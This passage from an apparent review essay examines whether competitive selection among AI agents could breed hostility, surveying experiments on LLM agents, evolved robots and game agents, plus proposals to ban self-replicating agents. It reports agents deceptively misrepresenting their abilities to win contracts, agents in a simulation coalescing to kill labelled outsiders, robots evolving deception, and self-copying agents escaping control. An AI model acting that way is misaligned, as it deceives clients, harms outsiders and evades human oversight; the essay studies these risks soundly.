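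Boudry thinks that self-copying agents will probably appear, through accident or malice, and would be very hard to eliminate completely. But Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and doubts that it would threaten human survival. This comparison would be less reassuring if escaped agents could redesign themselves faster than defenders could respond, which Boudry considers very implausible. Domestication may also affect how agents fare after they escape. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that returned to the wild, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive there, though many have managed it.

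### Agreement on a ban, and how to enforce it

Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that meeting Lewontin's requirements does not by itself make AI selfish. Boudry also endorses the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban releasing self-replicating agents. They differ mainly over how close the danger is and how much caution it justifies. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, but he allows for stricter rules where a catastrophe would be irreversible.

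A ban requires some way to tell when a system has begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators look for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other components persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some means of variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
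- Something selects among the variants, for example benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or similar tools.

By this list, the Darwin Gödel Machine already has heritable code, variation and selection. It differs from the ecosystem scenario in that it runs in a sandbox and its developers' program controls reproduction. Checking the properties one by one is therefore more informative than asking whether a system "evolves".

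Rana and Singh would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of where each version's prompts, memories and components came from. Before release, a developer would have to show that agents cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, that humans can revoke each variant, and that shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these requirements are prohibitions and tests, and the proposal gives no figures for how much replication or variation is too much.

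Checking for the five properties could show whether agents have begun to evolve, but not whether they are likely to evolve hostility. Anyone assessing the risk to outsiders would also need to know whether agents can damage the rivals, computers or people that limit their copying, and whether agents that do so spread further.

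## Experiments with selected populations of artificial agents

According to the fourth premise, agents produced by competitive selection will tend toward hostility unless something prevents it. A direct test would start with agents that inherit slightly different ways of treating outsiders. Researchers would let teams damage one another, copy the teams or agents that succeed, and count the attacks over many generations. Experiments with language models, simulated robots and game-playing networks have covered parts of this test, though in most of them agents never met a member of another group.

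### How a market changed a trait it did not price

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, each run had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random. The language model then rewrote a copy of that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

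In one of the two markets, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. At the start of the second market, the average agent used 309 tokens to earn 100 units, which would bankrupt it within five rounds.

A third condition had no payments, and each round the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. This control keeps variation and heredity but removes the link between performance and copying. If a trait changes the same way in this condition, the cause may be the alterations rather than selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

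| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market did not directly reward or penalise it. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. Prompts from the last rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, what the market rewarded, so no agent could have planned to skip its working to gain an advantage.

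The control strengthens this result. Rewriting alone seemed to raise accuracy, although the rise to 67% was not statistically significant, so selection must have overcome any such effect to lower accuracy to 10%. The other market's result is less impressive when compared with the control, because some of its rise to 94% may have come from rewriting and its agents did not use significantly more tokens than those in the control.

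This is good evidence that selection can change a correlated trait in language-model agents. Hostility toward humans would have to arise this way if agents never met humans in training. But the researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use were linked. Predicting hostility in the same way would require evidence that it is linked to something the market pays for. If agents that treat strangers well also earn more, selection will favour good treatment instead.

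The agents never interacted, so the experiment had no outsiders for them to attack. A silent calculator that gives a customer a wrong answer is a bad product, which is closer to neglect than to hostility. The result is more relevant to the dispute over whether markets act as breeders. Buyers in this market paid for wrong answers, so the agents that gave them were selected. Buyers who checked the sums would have selected different agents.

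Competition can also worsen behaviour without any copying between agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. A client who hires such an agent may end up worse off than if the agent had never bid. Because these agents changed by revising themselves, the experiment does not show what selection over a population would do.

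### Punishment among agents that compete to survive

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve language-model agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see what the recipient had last given, and what the recipient's partner had given before that. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

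Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those of GPT-4o became less generous. Developers have since replaced all three models, so their ranking matters less than how differently the same selection rule affected them. Starting conditions also mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation took hold, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it did not.

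In a second version, donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. All the agents knew that only the best half would survive, which may have given them a motive to weaken rivals. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. This left the Gemini populations much poorer.

The Gemini figure does not show that selection produced hostility. With 12 competitors, relative scoring rewards harming a random rival only if the rival loses more than 11 times as much as the attacker, and here the rival lost only twice as much. The three models also faced the same rules, so the large differences between them probably came from their earlier training. Vallinder and Hughes report only one punishment rate per model, so we can't tell whether punishment became more common over the generations.

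The experiment also had no control without selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore could not rule out that the way each model rewrites strategies caused much of the change. Every agent in a run belonged to one population, and the researchers left open what would happen if agents mostly met members of their own group and only occasionally met outsiders.

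### Robots that share with their clones

Experiments with evolved robots avoid this problem, because random mutation is not biased toward generosity. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) used simulations of a real wheeled robot a few centimetres long. Eight robots at a time searched an arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it equally among the other seven. A small neural network controlled this choice and the wheels, and 33 genes set the strengths of its connections.

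Each population had 200 such groups. Robots passed on their genes in proportion to their own rewards, including what others had shared with them, so selection acted on individuals. The researchers controlled relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each combination in 20 populations for 500 generations.

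Sharing spread whenever relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others.

The robots could not tell a clone from a stranger or remember past encounters. They shared with whoever was in the arena, and this was enough for altruism to evolve because the others were often clones. Ants help nestmates and can recognise outsiders, but the robots evolved to help without being able to recognise outsiders. No robot met a member of another group, and the researchers did not measure harm.

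Unrelated robots can evolve to withhold help. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots that always worked either with a clone or with a random, unrelated partner. After 500 generations, clones often helped each other, while unrelated robots helped less than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping. This is exclusion, but it isn't discrimination between insiders and outsiders, because each robot evolved with only one kind of partner.

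*After 150 years of watching* notes that deceptive strategies emerged when Floreano and colleagues studied how robots evolve to signal to one another. Deception goes further than withholding help because a false signal can leave the receiver worse off than no signal, so it may count as hostility. It also requires very little intelligence.

### Selecting for the success of the group

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined selection on individuals with selection on groups. The agents were neural networks that played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one place. Players can also tag one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the victim.

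Each agent had a policy network, which chose its moves, and a much smaller reward network, which adjusted the agent's reward based on the recent earnings of all five players. An agent could, for instance, be rewarded when others collected apples. The training program copied policy networks according to their individual scores. In the main version, all five players in a game had the same reward network, and the program copied reward networks according to the total score of the group.

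Without reward networks, groups earned almost nothing in Cleanup and quickly used up the apples in Harvest. Reward networks selected by individual score helped little when players met at random. Networks selected by group score did about as well as a reward rule that researchers had designed by hand.

In Harvest, the successful group-selected agents also tagged each other less than agents with individually selected reward networks. One likely reason is that each tag lowers the group's total by 51 points, so a reward network that encourages tagging makes its group score badly. But tagging remained common under group selection when the reward networks responded to players' expected earnings rather than their recent earnings.

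This result resembles Muir's experiment with hens, in which selecting whole families reduced pecking within cages. Groups of agents played in separate arenas and could not interfere with one another, so an agent had no outsiders to tag. Policy networks also joined new groups in every game, so an agent had no lasting team to defend. The tagging rate therefore measures harm within temporary groups.

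Groups do compete directly in a simulation by Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*. In one version, 60 groups of 35 agents meet in pairs. About one meeting in 13 leads to conflict, and the group with the higher average fitness is more likely to win. Within its group, each agent decides whether to pay c to produce a larger benefit for everyone. Agents that others catch contributing nothing get no share. An agent contributes if

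p × B ≥ (1 − π) × c

Here p is the chance that others observe the agent, B is the average share in the previous round and π is the agent's willingness to cooperate unobserved. If c is 1 and B is 2, an agent with a π of 0 contributes only if it has at least a 50% chance of being observed, while an agent with a π of 0.8 contributes if the chance is at least 10%.

Some agents inherit a tendency to conform. Their π rises toward 1 while most of their group cooperates and otherwise falls toward 0. This makes cooperative groups more cooperative and selfish groups more selfish, which increases the differences that selection between groups depends on. Conformists had the largest effect when they averaged about 10% of the population. When the benefits of cooperation were moderate, they usually at least doubled the amount of cooperation, not counting cooperation by mistake.

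The researchers set the rate of conflict, so the agents cannot choose to attack and hostility cannot evolve in the model. In the model's second version, groups never fight and instead search for food on a grid. Groups whose members do well grow, start new groups on neighbouring squares and crowd out their competitors. Conformists increased cooperation in much the same way in both versions, so competition between groups can strengthen cooperation within them even if no group attacks another.

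### Moral types that could rob and kill

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a prehistoric society in which language-model agents could attack outsiders. Each run started with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared about others in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Agents could gather plants, hunt, share health points, talk, reproduce, rob and fight. Children inherited their parent's type. Agents died when they ran out of health or reached age 20.

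The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for 80 steps each. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
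| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality survived most stably, and the totals support this. But most settings had only four runs, so the difference between surviving in two and surviving in three means little. In-group favouritism was very successful when food was plentiful. Kin-focused agents did best in that setting, including when the researchers repeated it with two other language models. These agents accepted help from universal agents and spent their surplus on their own children.

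The prompts determined much of the agents' behavior. Universal agents were told never to rob or fight, even if someone exploited them. Kin-focused agents were told they could rob, attack or kill anyone outside the family if it helped their relatives, and selfish agents were told they could lie, steal or fight. Another language model correctly guessed an agent's type from its actions about 89% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions, and describe which type survived as the emergent result.

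Even that result depended on the rules. According to the agents' instructions, an agent of average strength gained 3 health points from a successful robbery, but could gain 9 from gathering plants and about 13 from killing an animal. Hunting usually needed around four agents to succeed, and newborns were too weak to survive without help. These rules favoured cooperation, just as the rules of Choi and Bowles's simulation favoured fighters. If robbery had yielded more health than hunting, the selfish type might have done much better.

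Types also passed from parent to child without mutation, so selection could change how common the four types were but could not make a type more hostile or produce a new one. The simulation therefore tests which of four fixed types does best in one environment, and it cannot show whether peaceful agents would evolve into hostile ones.

One run with scarce food contained a clear case of hostility toward outsiders. At the first step, a reciprocal agent told others that two agents labeled selfish were threats and proposed working together to eliminate them. A kin-focused agent killed one of the two at step 10, and the two allies killed the other at step 15. Neither victim had reproduced. When types were hidden, selfish founders did reproduce, and their descendants died out about 30 steps later than selfish agents did when labels were visible. The labels served as tags that let agents identify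 a target before it had done anything.

The prompts made this kind of plan likely, although Zhou and colleagues stress that no prompt contained the plan itself. The prompts instructed agents to decide how to treat others according to their type, and the form in which agents recorded memories had a section for retaliation, with a choice between robbing and fighting. The labels were also accurate, since the selfish agents were allowed to steal and fight.

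The agent proposed the plan before any agent had reproduced, so selection cannot have produced it. The language model could already form a coalition against a labelled minority when the simulation began. Selection might make such behaviour more common in another population, but these 20 runs give little evidence that killing outsiders was the main reason agents succeeded. Universal agents, which were forbidden to fight, survived in half the runs with scarce food. Kin-focused agents survived in none of them, although one had struck the fatal blow against a selfish agent.

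Selfish agents did not side with their own type either. In the same run, one selfish agent attacked the other from the second step because it reasoned that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor.

The designs of these experiments differ as follows.

| Experiment | What passed to new agents | Whose success mattered | Contact with other groups | Harm the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
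| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Rewritten prompts | Individuals | None | None |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, as advice | Individuals | None | Punishment within one population |
| Waibel and colleagues | Genes for a neural network | Individuals | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy and reward networks | Individuals for policies, groups for rewards | None | Tagging within groups |
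| Odouard and colleagues | Strategies | Individuals and groups | Conflict at a set rate, or competition for food | None that agents chose |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unchanged moral types | Individuals | Constant | Robbery, fights and killings |

Agents in the simulated market had evolving prompts but no contact with each other, while those in the prehistoric society had contact but fixed prompts. An experiment that combined evolving prompts with contact could test the fourth premise much more directly. Researchers could start with teams of peaceful agents, let their prompts mutate and copy whole teams. They could compare teams that share an environment with teams that work separately, and include a control without selection.

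### Teams that recognised one another by their opening moves

In 2004, a team won a prisoner's dilemma contest with programs designed to discriminate against outsiders. The contest recreated a famous tournament in which computer programs play the game over many rounds. If both players cooperate in a round, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. According to *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, the winning team, from the University of Southampton, submitted 60 of the 223 entries.

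Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe their winning approach in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*. Each team member opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code. If the opponent played the same code, the two cooperated. If the opponent was the team's chosen leader, the member kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader the highest possible score. Ordinary members defected against everyone else for the rest of the game.

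This treatment was very damaging to cooperative rivals. In a game of 200 rounds, a rival that plays tit-for-tat and cooperates in the first round would earn 600 points with a cooperative partner but only 199 against a player that always defected. Bertram (2004), in *Iterated PD*, describes this as systematic punishment of programs outside the team. In the terms used for AI agents above, it is exclusion, because a rival still earns more than it would without the game.

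Refusing to cooperate with outsiders also lowered a team member's own score. A member that always defected against tit-for-tat would earn 204 points, when it could have earned 600 by cooperating. In the version that Rogers and colleagues analysed, the leader needed a high score, so it played tit-for-tat with outsiders. The contest rewarded the single best program, so ordinary members' low scores did not matter to the team as long as the leader's rivals scored badly too. Relative scoring thus gave the whole team a reason to lower outsiders' scores for the sake of one member's rank.

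Players had difficulty recognising teammates because the contest sometimes changed a move at random. If this happens to one move in ten, an eight-move code has a 43% chance of arriving intact. A shorter code gets through more often, but a stranger is more likely to play it by accident. Guards in an ant colony face the same trade-off between rejecting nestmates and admitting strangers. Rogers and colleagues eased the problem with error-correcting codes, which let a player recognise a teammate even if some of its moves have changed.

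They also report that their approach works in ecological tournaments, where strategies that score well become more common in the next round. Selection may therefore preserve a discriminating team once it exists. It is harder for selection to produce one, because a lone mutant with a new code has no partner that shares it and loses the points it could have earned by cooperating with others. A developer who copies whole teams of clones would remove this obstacle, since every member would receive the new code at once.

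## Group favouritism in language-model agents that were not selected for it

Selection can only spread behaviour that some variants already show. In evolved robots, new behaviour has to arise by random mutation, but language-model agents start with habits learned from human writing. If those habits include favouring one's own group, a developer who copies successful agents starts with a population in which favouritism is common. Favouritism after selection is then evidence that selection increased it only if it exceeds the starting level.

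### Group bias in the training text

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program classed each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human sentences from four collections of web text that developers commonly use for training, these odds were 68% and 70% higher, respectively.

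To test whether the training text causes the bias, researchers trained several small models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, "We are" sentences were 86% more likely than "They are" sentences to be positive, and "They are" sentences were 83% more likely to be negative. Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed the positive "We are" sentences and negative "They are" sentences from the posts, a retrained GPT-2 was about as biased as the original model, or less so. Models tuned to human preferences also tended to show less bias. These results are weak evidence of how a model would make decisions that affect people, because they cover only sentences about an unnamed "we" or "they".

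### Favouritism when giving has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested for group favouritism in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and the agents involved received a record of the allocation. Each agent then made separate test decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the insider minus the points it gave the outsider.

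In one version of the test, the agent had to give away all ten points and received nothing itself. In the other, it could keep as many as it liked. The label effect is the favouritism that group names produce when the agent sees no record of earlier rounds. The history effect is the extra favouritism that the record produces when the agent can also see the names.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
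|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the version where they had nothing to gain or lose. When these agents could keep points for themselves, their median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Agents also had nothing to gain or lose in all the earlier experiments of this kind that Chen found, so those experiments probably overestimated how much a bare label matters.

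History mattered more when giving had a cost, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds, then levelled off. It also extended to strangers who had a group's label but had never played.

Both changes come partly from how much the agents gave away. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, but most models kept less than 3 with one. Suppose an agent always gives insiders three-quarters of whatever it gives away. If it gives away four points, the insider gets 3 and the outsider 1, a difference of 2. If it gives away all ten, the difference is 5. If a history raised its giving from four points to ten, Chen's measure would show a history effect of 3 points, even though the agent still divided its gifts in the same proportion.

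### Copying what the group does

Favouritism changed direction in Chen's next experiment, which generosity cannot explain. Chen replaced the real records with scripted ones and hid the labels during the test decision. In the last script below, both groups favoured their own members, but the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
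|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared when agents had seen everyone split evenly. When agents had seen their own group favour the other group, all 18 models favoured the other group too. Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed attachment to their group and conform to the behaviour they have seen from it.

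An individual's record could override the group's. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, but the four smallest favoured the insider. The reputation models described earlier also predict less discrimination when agents can track individuals.

GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 split their points evenly in the live societies. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured its own group strongly after reading a scripted record of favouritism. Its agents had stayed fair in the live societies because they started with even splits and never saw anything else. Opus, by contrast, hardly favoured its own group even when all the other agents favoured theirs, though it did repay generous outsiders.

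A population of conformists could therefore settle into either fairness or favouritism, much as Choi and Bowles's simulated groups settled into peace or war. Conformity might also strengthen selection between teams. If each team copies its own early behaviour, its members become more alike and the teams differ more from each other, as happened among conformists in Odouard and colleagues' simulation.

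Chen also scripted five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. Favouritism then rose on some models and reversed on others. The effect was clearer when mistreatment came from two members of the agent's own group and the rest went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave much less to uninvolved insiders and mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders. A public reprimand by the rest of the group did more to restore agents' attachment to the group than an apology or the return of the points.

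On 11 of the 15 models, an established member received about 9 points and a newcomer about 1, though the newcomer had done nothing wrong. Chen describes the newcomer as starting with no record, not as facing hostility. This is exclusion, and nothing worse was possible in Chen's sharing task, because agents could withhold points but not take them.

### Conventions that no single agent preferred

Conformity can also give a population a preference that its members lacked. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered their last five meetings and did not know they belonged to a population. With three of the four models, all the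 agents were using the same letter by round 15.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference in their first choice. The bias came from how agents responded to mixed records. In a version with only two letters, agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A small minority of agents that always used the other letter could overturn a convention once there were enough of them.

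The experiment had no groups or outsiders, and the agents could not harm each other. But two populations that settled on different conventions would fail to coordinate when they met, like the teams with separate signals described earlier. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this problem. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with a mathematical model in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their simulations, whether a population divided along group lines depended on both the strength of the agents' bias and the share of agents that had it.

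### When the other group is human

Unlike Blue and Gold, humans and AI systems are not interchangeable groups. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but this bias vanished when the researchers described the other group as human. The researchers suggest that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only if the agent believes its partner is human. However, the agents gave up nothing by favouring their own group, so the bias between groups of agents may be as inflated as the label effect in the version of Chen's experiment where favouritism required no sacrifice.

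Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured trust instead of sharing. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and counted how often a model switched from its own answer to theirs.

| Description of the seven peers | Model adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
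| Model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

Models trusted other AI systems somewhat more than unlabelled peers. They did not significantly discount humans, but they did discount a group that differed from them only by an arbitrary colour. When the models reasoned step by step, most of these differences became too small to be significant. Distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate here because the outsiders were always wrong.

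Models may also favour AI systems even when no labels identify them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. Models chose GPT-4's product advertisements over the human-written ones 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The gaps were smaller for abstracts of scientific papers (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%). The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so they are a rough guide to whether the AI-written texts were simply better.

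Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that the human texts were real listings, abstracts and Wikipedia summaries, and that experts typically write the listings and abstracts. That makes poor human writing a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the models recognised which texts were AI-written.

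If language models favoured their own group, each model should especially favour its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the choices of all five models that Laurito and colleagues tested. After allowing for how appealing each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked AI text in general, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would probably have revealed a difference of 3.4 points or more. By contrast, every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time.

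In another experiment, by Tan and colleagues, models answering questions favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a model's own passage also repeats claims the model would make anyway, and passages by a sibling model had nearly the same advantage.

Hendrycks expected AI agents to favour one another because they share information. A shared preference for the same style of prose would have that effect even if the agents did not recognise one another as kin. It would also benefit people who let a model write their advertisements. A seller who writes without a model may lose a sale. This is exclusion rather than hostility, but the loss could be serious if models made most purchases.

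### From unequal sharing to hostile acts

Simulated groups do attack each other when researchers tell them that the other group is a threat. For *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two arbitrary groups and let them plan, talk and act for three simulated days. Throughout, they inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. In one condition, agents read that the other group threatened their safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat. In another, they read that it threatened their values and traditions, a symbolic threat. A third condition combined the two, and a fourth denied both.

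Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as strongly as symbolic threat did (model coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no difference. The hostile acts included disrupting meetings and verbally attacking the other group. Agents committed fewer hostile acts after an hour in which peaceful contact between groups was more frequent. That contact arose on its own, so the link is a correlation and may not be causal, though threat did not predict how much contact there was.

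This is hostility and not just unequal sharing, but the researchers had repeatedly told the agents "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or something similar. The comparison condition was not neutral either, since agents in it were told that they felt no threat. The team also chose Mistral models because models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. The experiment therefore shows that some language models respond to a described threat with hostile acts, not that arbitrary grouping alone leads to conflict.

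When selection acts on prompts, a single rewrite that happened to describe rival teams as dangerous could make an agent hostile. The spread of such prompts would depend on whether attacking rivals helped an agent get copied.

### Prompt wording and remembered experiments

Language models are trained on descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers repeat with them. Sorting people into meaningless groups and asking them to divide rewards is a classic experiment in social psychology, so an agent that favours its own group may be reproducing a result from its training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations with language models. Leading models identified the purpose of a study from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and 50.6% of prompts contained constraints that predetermined the outcome. When the auditors repeated five experiments with better controls, the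 reported collective effects often disappeared or reversed.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to the letter-matching experiment. Barrie and Törnberg showed the experiment's instructions to 14 models, most of which recognised a coordination game and knew that players should repeat a successful choice. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) notes that the models thought they faced a single opponent. If each pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the population would never have agreed on one. The reply is most convincing for the collective bias, because an agent can know the game without knowing which letter should win.

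In Chen's study, agents favoured outsiders when their own group had done so. An agent reciting the classic result would have favoured its own group, so this rules out simple recital. It does not rule out a more general habit of continuing whatever pattern the prompt contains, which would look the same as conformity.

When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. On the nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

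Selection can act on an agent's group favouritism whether or not it comes from a psychology experiment described in the training data, provided that the agent's copies show the same favouritism and it affects their scores. The source matters more for predicting how agents will behave at work, because an agent that discriminates only when a prompt resembles such an experiment may treat outsiders quite differently when it shares a server with them.

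## Training methods that could prevent exclusion and hostility

The fourth premise is that agents produced by selection between groups will tend toward hostility unless something prevents it. Developers could try to prevent it by changing how they score agents, which agents meet, or what agents know about one another. But most of the research concerns exclusion, in which agents that trained together cannot work with anyone else.

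### Private codes

Suppose a scout sees whether a parcel is in the north or south room. It shows a red or blue light to a carrier, which then chooses a room. Both get 1 point if the carrier chooses correctly. Red can mean north or south, and either code works equally well if both agents use it. The scout can also point at the room, which any carrier understands, but pointing takes time and reduces the reward by 0.1.

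| Scout | Carrier for which red means north | Carrier for which red means south |
|---|---|---|
| Shows red for north | 1 | 0 |
| Shows red for south | 0 | 1 |
| Points | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A team that trains only with its own members will learn to use the lights, because they score 1 within the team and pointing scores 0.9. If half of all teams settle on each code, a scout that uses lights averages 0.5 with carriers from other teams. When the two codes are opposite, the pair does worse than if the carrier had ignored the light and guessed. As with the mismatched teams described earlier, this is exclusion rather than sabotage, and pointing would fix it.

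Exclusion of this kind can still cause damage. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes randomly relabeling the partner's view of the game during training. In the example, the training program would swap red and blue for the carrier in half the games. Signaling with the lights would then average 0.5 and pointing 0.9, so the scout would learn to point. The method works only if the developer knows which features of a game are interchangeable.

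In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from others. Agents trained by a standard method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Training with other-play raised the average between agents from different runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a conventional one.

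Researchers can also train an agent with many different partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes fictitious co-play, in which researchers train 32 partners separately and save untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from this collection, so it cannot rely on one private code. But the collection may lack some behaviours of real partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), agents trained with partners that never used tomatoes in a cooking game played poorly with people.

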